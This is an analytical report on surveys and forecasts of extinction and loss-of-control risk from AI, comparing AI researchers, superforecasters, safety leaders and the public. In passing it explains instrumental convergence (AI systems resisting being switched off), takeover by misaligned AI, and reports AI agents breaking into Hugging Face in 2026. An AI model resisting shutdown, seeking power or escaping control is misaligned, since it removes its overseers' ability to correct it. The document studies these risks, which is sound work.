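A related suspicion is that people who already worried about AI were more eager to take part. Grace concedes that AI safety researchers probably did respond more often, and says that a few people wrote to check that their safety-minded colleagues had been invited. But she notes that only 10.3% of respondents said the social impact of smarter-than-human machines was a particular interest, and that the median for the extinction questions was still 5% among people who had given the subject little or very little thought. Enthusiasts therefore can't be raising the median, since it is the same without them.

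The reply works less well for the mean, which depends on the highest answers. People who had thought a lot about the subject gave a median of 9% for extinction or severe disempowerment. If they are overrepresented, the mean of 16% is somewhat too high.

Grace and colleagues' defence of the median also invites the opposite complaint, because it relies on people for whom the topic had come up in a few conversations at most, including some who couldn't remember ever thinking about it. Their 5% could mean little more than "unlikely, but who knows". Grace answers that researchers who have thought harder give similar or somewhat higher numbers, so more thought doesn't seem to make the worry go away. But as she and her colleagues admit in the paper, those researchers may have thought more because they were already worried. To find out how thinking changes the answers, someone would have to take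 a random group of researchers, have them study the arguments on both sides for a few days, and ask them again.

The paper is also inconsistent about how much the two groups differ. In one table, 71% of those who had thought a lot gave extremely bad outcomes a probability above 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. Another table gives both groups a median of 5% for the same outcomes. If 71% of a group answer above 10%, its median must also be above 10%, so at least one of the tables is wrong. It is best not to quote the 71% figure until AI Impacts explains the discrepancy.

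### Can the numbers be taken literally?

Grace and her critics largely agree that the framing of a question affects researchers' forecasts. In 2023, researchers gave high-level machine intelligence, which can do every task, an even chance of arriving by 2047. They gave the automation of all occupations an even chance by 2116, although an occupation is little more than a set of tasks. In the 2024 round, the two dates were still 56 years apart. Asking for a year instead of a probability also changes the forecasts a great deal.

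Karger and colleagues (2023) found an even more extreme result in an experiment with college graduates. They gave some participants examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". These participants' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI were nearly a million times lower than those from people who gave ordinary percentages.

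Grace says that this has been observed only once, to her knowledge, and that nobody has shown the tiny numbers to be more accurate than the usual ones. She adds that a researcher who believes the chance is 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%. This is a good answer to the idea that people round up, but a weaker one if many of them have no number in mind and take their cue from the format, because 5% feels small on a scale that runs to 100. The AI Impacts respondents know more mathematics than the average graduate, which may make the format less likely to sway them. AI Impacts could test this cheaply by giving a few hundred of them the "1 in X" version.

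The mean answers to the three extinction wordings, by contrast, differed by no more than five points. This suggests that small changes in wording have little effect, but all three questions asked for a percentage in the same way, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of the answer format.

AI researchers are also not trained forecasters, and their predictions can shift quickly. Their expected date for high-level machine intelligence barely changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in the following year, when ChatGPT appeared. Their answers about extinction hardly changed over that year. If researchers had based their estimates of the danger on how soon powerful AI would arrive, those answers should have changed too.

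Grace points out another weakness: the questions combine extinction with severe disempowerment, so nobody knows which of the two respondents had in mind. She suspects from their written comments that many were thinking of something other than extinction. Newspapers that report the result as a "risk of extinction" are therefore overstating it. The combination is less of a problem for measuring worry about losing control, because a lasting loss of control would amount to permanent disempowerment.

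### Funding and missing researchers

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the 2023 round by connecting it with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use resources to do as much good as possible. The movement has come to treat AI as a threat comparable to nuclear weapons. Its critics say that speculation about the distant future distracts from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and privacy violations.

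Open Philanthropy, a foundation, funded the 2023 survey. Grace argues that funding for this work has been easy to find, so her team has little reason to please anyone, and that it would be odd to spend about $100,000 on rewards to reduce bias while secretly trying to create it. She is probably right that nobody distorted the answers. But as with opinion polls, those who run and fund a survey have more influence over the choice of questions. AI Impacts asked respondents four differently worded questions about catastrophe, and the answers to those made the headlines. The survey also covered present-day harms and found more concern about some of them. The complaint about distraction is therefore mostly about how people use the results, and is not a reason to doubt the 5% or the 10%.

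Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented in the 2024 round, because these companies publish less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts takes its names. The people who work most closely with the most capable systems are thus becoming harder to survey. In 2023, the median answer to the extinction questions was 5% among respondents in both industry and academia, but "industry" includes many firms that don't build frontier AI.

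The nonprofit Palisade Research has filmed interviews with 22 people who work or worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and has published 12 of them, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Some of the interviewees put the chance of human extinction at 10% or far higher. They are not a representative sample, because Palisade found them through its own contacts and acknowledges that members of safety teams are overrepresented.

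### Two camps of experts

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field asked 111 AI experts about common arguments for and against worrying about AI. Their answers fell into two clusters. Experts in one cluster see AI as a controllable tool, while those in the other see it as an uncontrollable agent, meaning something that pursues its own goals and may not let people stop it. The two groups disagreed about how important AI safety is.

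Only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to adopt the same intermediate aims because these are useful for almost anything. For example, a system told to cure a disease and one told to make money will both do better if they have more computing power and nobody switches them off. Instrumental convergence is the main theoretical reason to expect a misaligned AI system to resist human control without being programmed to.

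The experts who worried least were also the least familiar with such concepts. This could be because people who find an argument plausible are more likely to read about it and learn its vocabulary, though people who fear AI often conclude that the others would worry too if they knew the arguments. Some experts may also know the idea but not the term. Even if Field had drawn the 111 respondents at random, the 21% would have a margin of error of almost eight points.

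Still, the finding helps explain the AI Impacts results. If most researchers have never come across the main argument that AI systems might seek power, it is less surprising that they rated power-seeking the least likely of the eleven traits. Many of their probabilities for extinction would then be general impressions of how dangerous a powerful technology might be, not based on a view about whether AI systems would resist control.

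### Newer surveys of researchers

No large survey has repeated the AI Impacts questions since July 2026. Cybernews, a cybersecurity news site, surveyed 103 AI researchers in October 2026 and ranked three types of danger: misuse, misalignment and structural harm, which is unintended damage that builds up as AI changes the economy and institutions. With so few respondents, the order could easily be due to chance. If each researcher picked one danger and the votes were split fairly evenly, two dangers would have to be about 16 percentage points apart before chance became an unlikely explanation. Even a clear ranking would show only which danger researchers put first.

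In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reported in early November that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, about a third preferred slower progress. The comparison is weak because AI Impacts asked which speed would make researchers most optimistic and offered two faster options, though opinion may well have shifted after the summer's events. Sandle may also be describing the Cybernews survey, which finished fieldwork only weeks earlier. If so, "more than half" could easily be a minority among AI researchers in general, because a sample of 103 has a margin of error of nearly ten points.

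The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues is the largest of the recent ones. AI Impacts, which runs a competing survey, describes it as 53% larger than its own 2023 round, or about 4,250 people, but with a response rate of only 4%. If that rate is correct, the larger sample can't make up for the 96% of invited researchers who didn't take part.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing a summary of the group's views. In late 2025, 272 experts from various countries rated 24 AI risks. They judged that 18 of the 24 have a more than 10% chance of leading to a catastrophe by 2030 if the world carries on as usual. They thought this was true of five even with practical safeguards in place, including dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and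 the concentration of power.

These numbers look far more alarming than the AI Impacts medians because they cover only five years, but "catastrophe" has a much lower threshold here. It includes more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which a single severe hurricane can cause. Harm from "dangerous capabilities" could also come from misuse rather than loss of control. The study suggests that experts who have seen one another's answers still expect serious trouble from AI soon, but it doesn't show how many of them expect AI to escape human control.

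## What do forecasters and AI safety specialists say, and how much weight do their numbers carry?

In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3%. In February 2026, people who lead work on AI safety and other existential risks gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. Superforecasters have a proven record, but not on questions like this one. None of these groups gave a separate figure for losing control of AI.

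### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The institute, a nonprofit, recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers.

Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of specialists, before moving to mixed teams where the two groups argued with each other. Finally, each team read another team's written case and could revise its forecasts again. The institute offered incentives for thoughtful forecasts and explanations, for persuading others and for updating (Karger et al., *Forecasting existential risks*, 2023).

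Prizes for accuracy don't work for questions about extinction, because nobody would be left to pay a forecaster who correctly predicted it, and those who predicted survival would have to wait until 2100. For such questions the institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting one another's forecasts. The method assumes that thinking harder about a question brings people closer to the truth, and that they have no better way to predict what the others will say.

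The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), who are critics of such forecasts, give this report's most detailed breakdown of the AI results in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. The middle half of the estimates ran from 0.25% to 12% among AI experts and from almost zero to 1% among superforecasters. The AI experts' upper quartile was 48 times their lower quartile, while their median was eight times the superforecasters' median, so the experts disagreed with one another more than the two groups disagreed with each other.

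*The extinction tournament* defines "extinction" as fewer than 5,000 people being left alive. Superforecasters gave a 2.1% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, which was higher than their estimate for extinction. Someone who expected people to lose control of AI permanently but not to die in large numbers would have given a low answer to both questions.

AI was only part of what worried the participants. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The figures for a catastrophe from any cause were 20% and 9%.

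Months of argument barely narrowed these gaps; Karger and colleagues found "minimal convergence". Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, although they could earn money by persuading others. Either they already knew the arguments, or there was too little evidence for any argument to persuade them.

### Sceptics and worried forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute followed up in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a sceptical group of nine superforecasters and two specialists, and a concerned group of 11. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) gives the sceptical group's estimate of the risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe as 0.1% and the concerned group's as 25%.

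That 250-fold gap is weak evidence about experts in general, because the institute picked people who disagreed strongly. The study's findings on why they disagreed are more useful. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, many of the disagreements came from fundamental differences in worldview that go beyond AI. For example, people who think societies usually adapt to a dangerous technology in time will expect the same with AI, and may not change their minds when a new AI system passes more tests.

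### A standing panel of experts

Since June 2025, the institute has asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) questions about AI every month. Early on, the panel had 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists, 119 policy specialists and 60 superforecasters. Panelists explain each forecast in writing. The institute chooses prominent people, such as highly cited researchers, and questions the same panel repeatedly so it can check their accuracy over time.

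The mix of professions seems to matter less than one might expect. In the first three waves of questions, which were mostly about AI's progress and use, the institute made 408 comparisons between professions and found 32 statistically significant differences, where chance alone would produce about 20. The professions could still differ more in their views on catastrophe than in their views on progress.

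The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the ninth survey wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The institute asked how likely an AI-related catastrophe is to kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. It asked this under two scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the slow one, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks. The table gives the experts' median answers.

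| Progress in AI by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the rapid world, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe this large from any cause at 15% by 2100. The typical expert attributed about two-thirds of the risk to AI in that world and about 30% in the slow one.

The institute also asked about a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance of happening by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave it 70%. So superforecasters don't think AI is safe, and the low figures they gave for extinction in 2022 reflected doubt that a disaster would be that severe.

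The institute's account of this wave includes no question on loss of control. Panellists most often expected the smaller disaster to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. Any of these could cause a disaster without a loss of control. A direct question would need an event that outsiders can verify, such as an AI system running for a month on computers from which its developers can't remove it. The wave closed five weeks before Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in, so the answers don't reflect that event.

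### Forecasting an event and forecasting a vote

In an earlier LEAP survey, the institute gave panellists descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each one as the best match for reality. On average, the experts expected 23% to choose the rapid description and 28% the slow one. These figures are easy to misread as the probabilities of rapid and slow progress, and the first version of the institute's report mistakenly presented them that way.

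A predicted vote share differs from a probability. Suppose one expert is sure that progress will be moderate but expects 23% of her colleagues to call it rapid. Another sees a 23% chance of rapid progress, and expects everybody to vote for "rapid" if it happens and nobody to if it doesn't. Both would answer 23%, though the first thinks rapid progress won't happen. After critics pointed this out in November 2025, the institute corrected its wording.

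This matters for anyone who wants a single LEAP figure for catastrophe. The obvious method is to weight the answer for each world by the chance of that world:

P(catastrophe) = P(slow) × 2% + P(moderate) × m + P(rapid) × 10%

Here m is the chance of catastrophe in the moderate world, presumably between 2% and 10%. With weights of 28%, 49% and 23%, the total chance by 2100 is between about 4% and 8%. But those weights are vote shares, so the total isn't the panel's forecast.

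Reciprocal scoring in the XPT could blur the same distinction. Participants gave their own estimates of extinction risk, but the prize went to those who best predicted other people's estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the published medians are now an obvious guide for anyone scored this way again. A second tournament might produce closer agreement just because participants had read the results of the first.

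### The leaders of AI safety

The February 2026 figures come from people attending the Summit on Existential Security, a small invitation-only meeting for leaders and prominent thinkers in the field. The organisers asked, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" The 59 respondents who agreed to have their answers made public gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The middle half of answers ranged from 14% to 50%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

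Nobody in the group answered below 5%, which is 13 times the median superforecaster's answer in the XPT, though the XPT question covered only extinction from AI. Selection could produce a pattern like this even if everyone answered carefully, because people who conclude that AI may end humanity are more likely to make AI safety their career than people who conclude it won't.

A made-up example shows how strong this effect can be. Of 1,000 people who have studied the arguments, 600 put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, 300 at 10% and 100 at 40%. If 1% of the first group, 10% of the second and 40% of the third go to work in the field, the field has 6 people who say 1%, 30 who say 10% and 40 who say 40%. The median is then 1% among everyone who studied the arguments and 40% among those who work in the field.

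The summit survey is subject to two more kinds of selection, because organisers choose whom to invite and respondents choose whether to release their answers. One critic guessed that the invitees represent about 30% of the thinking on existential risk and AI safety. Other camps, such as campaigners for a pause in AI development, may have had few people there.

None of this shows that 25% is too high. Volcanologists probably worry about eruptions more than most people, and they also know more about them. The survey can show what the leaders of this movement believe, but it leaves out people who read the same arguments and weren't convinced, so it can't show what a typical well-informed person would believe after reading them.

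Even in this group, the figure doesn't measure fear of losing control. The question doesn't mention AI, and one respondent said most of their estimate came from the wider effects of technological advance, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Another put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they thought would not necessarily be bad. When asked where the field should put more resources, 43 of the 59 wanted more for preventing people from using AI to seize power. On average they wanted slightly less for preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, though those who expected human-level AI soon tended to want more.

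| Who and when | Outcome by 2100 | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the XPT, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the XPT, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 3% |
| Sceptical group in the follow-up, 2023 | AI causes an existential catastrophe | 0.1% |
| Concerned group in the follow-up, 2023 | AI causes an existential catastrophe | 25% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI-related catastrophe kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2% (slow progress), 10% (rapid) |
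| Leaders in existential risk and AI safety, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, whatever the cause | 25% |

### What the numbers rest on

The argument over such figures became front-page news in September 2026. The day after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, wrote that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. CBS News quotes the post in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*.

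News reports changed the attribution of Hubinger's estimate and possibly its time frame. The News International's *Can we really prevent an AI extinction event?* (2026), reporting a response from researchers at Princeton, called the estimate an "admission" by Anthropic, although Hubinger had spoken for himself. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) attributed a forecast of more than 10% by 2030 to an Anthropic "whistleblower". If that was Hubinger's figure, the newspaper had shortened its period from ten years to four. A steady yearly risk that adds up to 10% over ten years comes to about 4% over four.

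Other well-known people have given widely different figures. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists 99.99% from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, about 20% from Elon Musk and 10 to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI. Hinton himself said that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". The clearest warning about control, reported without a number in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026), came from the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

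Two years earlier, Narayanan and Kapoor had argued against relying on such numbers. They say a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by counting similar past events, calculating from a theory, or offering a personal judgement. Car insurers count past accidents, and their estimates vary by perhaps 20% depending on which drivers they include. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid impact that ended a civilisation, but they have recorded thousands of small impacts and can use physics to extrapolate from those to the frequency of large ones.

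AI offers neither kind of support, though some researchers have looked for comparable events. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) collected possible comparisons while accepting that superhuman AI has no real precedent. Forecasters have used events such as the extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that these comparisons provide no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it, which are the main things in doubt. Counting deaths caused by AI so far wouldn't help either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal argues that the count would probably imply a tiny risk, but only from today's systems.

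That leaves forecasters relying on personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor read the explanations that XPT participants wrote and found speculation anyone might offer. In one scenario, an AI system cools the planet because computers run faster in the cold, and accidentally wipes out humanity. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that forecasters have no special knowledge or models that make their hunches about AI extinction better than other people's.

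Their case against the precision of the numbers is strong, since nobody on the other side has produced a model that explains why the answer should be 3% and not 0.3%. The same case is weaker as a reason for calm. The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times that predictions are guesses, and she has written that they vary so much "because we are clueless", yet she also thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth. If people really are clueless, wide disagreement shows that most of the forecasts are badly wrong, but not whether they are too high or too low.

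### Can a good record help?

*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues in reply to Narayanan and Kapoor that probabilities make people accountable, because others can check whose predictions about AI come true.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for ordinary events but not for very rare ones. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other never goes below 1%, and so overstates a one-in-a-million chance by a factor of 10,000. The question is how many predictions it would take before we could tell from their scores, with 95% confidence, which forecaster was better.

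Call the floor ε, here 0.01, and suppose that true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The two forecasters differ only on events below the floor, which are a share ε of the total. On those events the second one loses, on average, an amount proportional to ε. The average loss over all events is therefore proportional to ε². Luck also moves the scores, and its effect on an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of predictions, N. For luck to be smaller than the loss,

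1/√N < ε², so N > 1/ε⁴ = 1/0.01⁴ = 100,000,000

That figure is for a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes most heavily. For the Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between forecast and outcome, their estimate is about a trillion.

The figure of a hundred million questions assumes that the two forecasters answer different ones. If they answered the same questions, luck would affect both almost equally, and the number needed would fall to about 100,000 by a rough calculation. That is still more than anyone will ever answer, and the XPT had only 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025.

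Scoring can also encourage forecasters to give estimates that are too high. Under the logarithmic rule, anyone who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so a person unsure whether to say 0.01% or 1% has reason to report the higher figure. But the rule can't have had much influence on the XPT's superforecasters, since a quarter of them answered close to zero.

The Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters and specialists did about equally well overall on the tournament's 38 questions. This weakens a common argument for preferring the superforecasters' lower estimate of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that anyone who relies on these numbers should choose the superforecasters', because research had found trained forecasters to be better than specialists. The result doesn't favour the specialists' 3% either, since the questions covered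 short periods and several subjects besides AI.

Some of the misses were about AI itself. Superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in 2025, according to a machine-written summary in Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)*. One miss proves little, because about one in 43 events given a 2.3% chance should happen. But LEAP's experts also seem to have been too cautious about mathematics. In 2025, only 23% of them expected AI to master FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2030. QbitAI reported that Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, declared its hardest tier saturated in September 2026.

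The panel's experts rated catastrophe by 2100 five times as likely in a world of rapid progress. If they underestimated how fast AI would progress, they would have to raise their overall estimates of risk to be consistent. The sceptics in the 2023 study might not raise theirs, if their doubts were never about how capable AI would become.

### What a decision needs

Carrying on as before is also a choice, and defenders of forecasts say that every choice governments and individuals make assumes some level of risk. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) writes that he joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute while unsure how worried to be. He reasoned that if mathematicians could cut the chance of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives on average. The multiplication is right, but the 0.1% is as much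 a guess as any P(doom).

Narayanan and Kapoor object to using this kind of reasoning in public policy. They argue that with billions of lives at stake, even a 1% guess would seem to justify stopping AI development, and that governments owe people a better explanation before restricting what people do. They prefer policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. A reader commenting under their essay replied that uncertainty can be a reason for restrictions as well as against them. Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, which is also a judgement about the same unknown future.

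People also interpret the same number very differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only if their figure were about a thousand times lower.

Lohn, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, would keep the numbers but ask for more of them. He divides a person's confidence into three parts that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). An ordinary probability reflects only the balance between the first two:

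probability = C / (C + N)

One expert might have C = 0.25, N = 0.75 and no ignorance. Another might have C = 0.001, N = 0.003 and I = 0.996. Both would answer 25% in a survey, but the first claims to know a lot, while the second has almost no evidence either way and can't rule out catastrophe. A minister who knew this might reasonably fund protection in response to the first expert and research in response to the second. Each expert's estimate of their own ignorance would still be a personal judgement, but surveys that ask only for a probability don't record it.

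A single probability also doesn't show what the forecaster expects people to do about the danger. Some LEAP panellists gave low figures because they thought smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a tenth of humanity died. The median panellist gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the release of an AI system by 2030. If governments did nothing because the figures were low, one of the reasons for those low figures would no longer hold.

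## When the public and experts answer the same question, who is more worried?

In surveys conducted in 2023 and 2024 that put the same questions to both groups, the US public was more worried about AI than AI experts were. In the 2024 survey, 35% of US adults but only 20% of experts thought AI was very or extremely likely to cause major harm to humans within 20 years. A 2026 forecasting survey found the opposite for a more precisely defined disaster, which the median expert gave a 62% chance by 2050 and the median member of the public gave 35%. None of the three surveys included a question directly about whether people might become unable to correct or stop AI systems.

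### A share of people and a probability

Quinnipiac's finding that 73% of Americans are concerned about human survival can't be compared with the median probability of 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023 for extinction or severe disempowerment. The 73% is the share of people whose concern passes a certain level, not an estimate of how likely the outcome is.

Both figures could describe the same group. Suppose eleven colleagues put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at

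0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 5, 10, 10, 20 and 40%

and each of them is at least somewhat concerned if their own figure is 2% or more. Eight of the eleven are then concerned, which is 73%, and the median is 5%. A newspaper could report that almost three-quarters of the group fear for human survival, or that the typical member thinks humanity has a 95% chance of getting through, and it would be right either way.

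Either figure can also change without the other. If the eight concerned colleagues all doubled their estimates, the median would rise to 10%, but the share concerned would still be 73%. If they kept their original estimates but worried only at 10% or higher, the share concerned would fall to 36% and the median would stay at 5%.

To compare the public with experts, researchers have to give both groups the same wording and answer options at about the same time and summarise the answers in the same way, which few have done.

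### Voters and researchers in October 2023

Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, asked the public and experts about 18 dangers from advanced AI. For the experts, they emailed 8,000 people who had published at one of three leading machine-learning conferences in the previous three years, and offered them $50 for a ten-minute survey. Only 118 finished it, about 1.5% of those invited. The response rate for AI Impacts' 2023 survey was about ten times higher. The experts' average age was 32, and 99 were men. For the public, the team recruited 400 registered US voters through an online platform, paid them $10 each, and dropped four who failed all three attention checks.

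The voter sample is less precise than its size suggests. The team had to weight it heavily to make it resemble the electorate, and the design effect of 2.8 means it is only as precise as a simple random sample of about 140 people.

The email inviting experts also had the subject line "Survey on Societal-Scale AI Risks", while the notice to voters mentioned only societal issues, so only experts could decide whether to take part based on how they felt about AI risk. The real gap between the groups is larger than measured if worried experts were keener to answer, and smaller if experts who wanted to dispel the fears were keener.

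Each danger had its own page with two sliders. On the first, respondents gave the likelihood of the event "in the next decade or two", from 0 to 100%. On the second, they rated its impact on society, from negligible to catastrophic. Three of the dangers were existential:

- dystopia, in which AI overtakes the world's governments and imposes a form of government that most of humanity doesn't accept;
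- the collapse of civilisation, for example because people lose control of an automated food supply;
- human extinction.

The dystopia item comes closest to loss of control because it describes a kind of severe disempowerment. But it leaves out a takeover that most people would accept and any loss of control that stops short of government.

Voters rated AI's dangers as both more likely and more damaging than experts did. The paper expresses the differences as regression coefficients, 0.306 for likelihood and 0.649 for impact, and chance can't plausibly explain either. If they come from the type of regression described in the paper's methods, they can be turned back into percentages by using odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

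voters' odds = experts' odds × e^coefficient

If experts considered a danger 30% likely, its odds would be 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.43. Multiplying by e^0.306, or 1.36, gives odds of 0.58, which correspond to a likelihood of 37% among voters. The coefficient for the existential dangers was larger, at 0.656, so a danger that experts put at 10% would come out at about 18% among voters. The 30% and 10% are hypothetical, but the examples show that the difference between the groups was real and modest, much smaller than the gap between 73% and 5%.

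The two groups agreed much more about how the dangers ranked. Both considered existential dangers much less likely than economic or ethical harms, but more damaging if they happened. Voters rated misuse, such as terrorists with AI weapons, as more damaging relative to other dangers than experts did.

Respondents' impact ratings for extinction correlated with their ratings for the other existential dangers, at 0.73 among experts and 0.66 among voters. There would be no correlation if everyone had given extinction the maximum rating, "catastrophic", so some people must have rated it lower. Perhaps they took its likelihood into account because the question asked how impactful it "might be". In that case, the finding that voters see AI's dangers as both likelier and more severe is partly one difference counted twice.

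### Sliders that start at zero

Both sliders started at zero, and people who adjust an answer from a starting value tend to stop too close to it, so this probably lowered everyone's ratings. It would distort the comparison only if one group relied on the starting point more than the other, as people in a hurry might. The typical voter and the typical expert both took about 10.3 minutes, or at most 17 seconds for each of the 36 sliders. That is a short time to make a judgement about the collapse of civilisation, but neither group was rushing more than the other.

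A bigger problem is that the sliders recorded small probabilities poorly. They moved in steps of 1%, so an expert who put the chance of extinction at 0.1% had to choose either 0% or 1%, ten times their estimate. A voter with no idea might have dragged the handle to the middle, and a few such answers would raise the average considerably.

The team could have tested for the first problem by starting the handle at a random point for each respondent, or by hiding it until the respondent clicked on the scale. Testing for the second problem would require a scale that goes below 1%.

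The survey is now mainly of historical interest. Voters and experts answered it less than a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and nearly three years before AI agents broke into Hugging Face.

### Adults and AI experts in 2024

Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses much larger samples. Its fieldwork ran from August to October 2024, so it also predates the events of 2026. The public sample was 5,410 members of Pew's standing panel. To find experts, Pew listed everyone who had presented or published at 21 conferences in 2023 and 2024. The conferences ranged from research meetings such as NeurIPS to trade events such as the AI and Big Data Expo, and some dealt with ethics or public policy.

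After removing people who lived outside the United States, Pew Research Center had a list of 8,377 people, with email addresses for 7,933. The first 600 invitations drew so few responses that Pew waited for the university term to begin and offered a $25 gift card. In total, 1,013 experts responded, a rate of 12%. Two-thirds of them worked at universities and about a fifth at private companies. About three-quarters were men, and 40% were still students. Pew did not weight the answers and says they represent only the experts who replied.

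| | US adults | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 15% |
| AI is more likely to benefit them personally than harm them | 24% | 76% |
| AI will have a positive impact on the US over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| AI is very or extremely likely to make humans more productive | 17% | 74% |
| AI is very or extremely likely to cause major harm to humans | 35% | 20% |
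| Very or extremely concerned about job losses | 56% | 25% |
| Very or extremely concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |
| AI will have a negative impact on elections | 50% | 61% |

The public and experts differ most on the benefits of AI. The gap is 57 points on productivity and 52 on personal benefit, but only 15 on major harm. Experts are about as concerned as the public about inaccurate information, and more pessimistic about elections.

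This affects how to read the survey's best-known figures, that 51% of the public and 15% of experts are more concerned than excited about AI. The question records only which feeling is stronger, so an expert who is as worried as a member of the public but expects more good from AI will give a different answer. The 36-point gap therefore exaggerates how much less experts worry.

The question about major harm is the better measure of worry, and the full set of answers shows whether the result depends on where one stops counting:

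| How likely AI is to cause major harm to humans | US adults | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely likely | 15% | 6% |
| At least very likely | 35% | 20% |
| At least somewhat likely | 67% | 50% |
| Not sure | 14% | 4% |

The public is more worried than the experts at every cut-point. Leaving out people who weren't sure widens the gap at the second cut-point from 15 points to about 20. But half the experts thought it at least somewhat likely that the technology they work on would cause major harm to humans within 20 years, so it would be wrong to call them unworried.

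### How close these questions come to loss of control

"Major harm to humans" covers harm from any cause, including criminals, careless engineers and machines that nobody can switch off. Pew Research Center also asked how likely AI is to think on its own within 20 years. About 40% of adults considered this very or extremely likely, while 48% of experts thought it unlikely. This question seems closer to loss of control, but an AI system could think for itself and still follow instructions, or escape human control without thinking in any ordinary sense.

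The survey used the word "control" only in reference to whether and how AI is used in people's own lives. Similar shares of experts (57%) and the public (55% of adults) wanted more of that control.

One result does bear on passive loss of control, the kind that comes from handing over too many decisions. 13% of adults thought AI would ever reach a point where they would trust it to make important decisions for them, compared with 51% of experts. Experts may be right that AI will earn this trust. But if passive loss of control is a real danger, their lower level of worry isn't reassuring about it, because they are more willing to delegate.

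### A forecast that reverses the order

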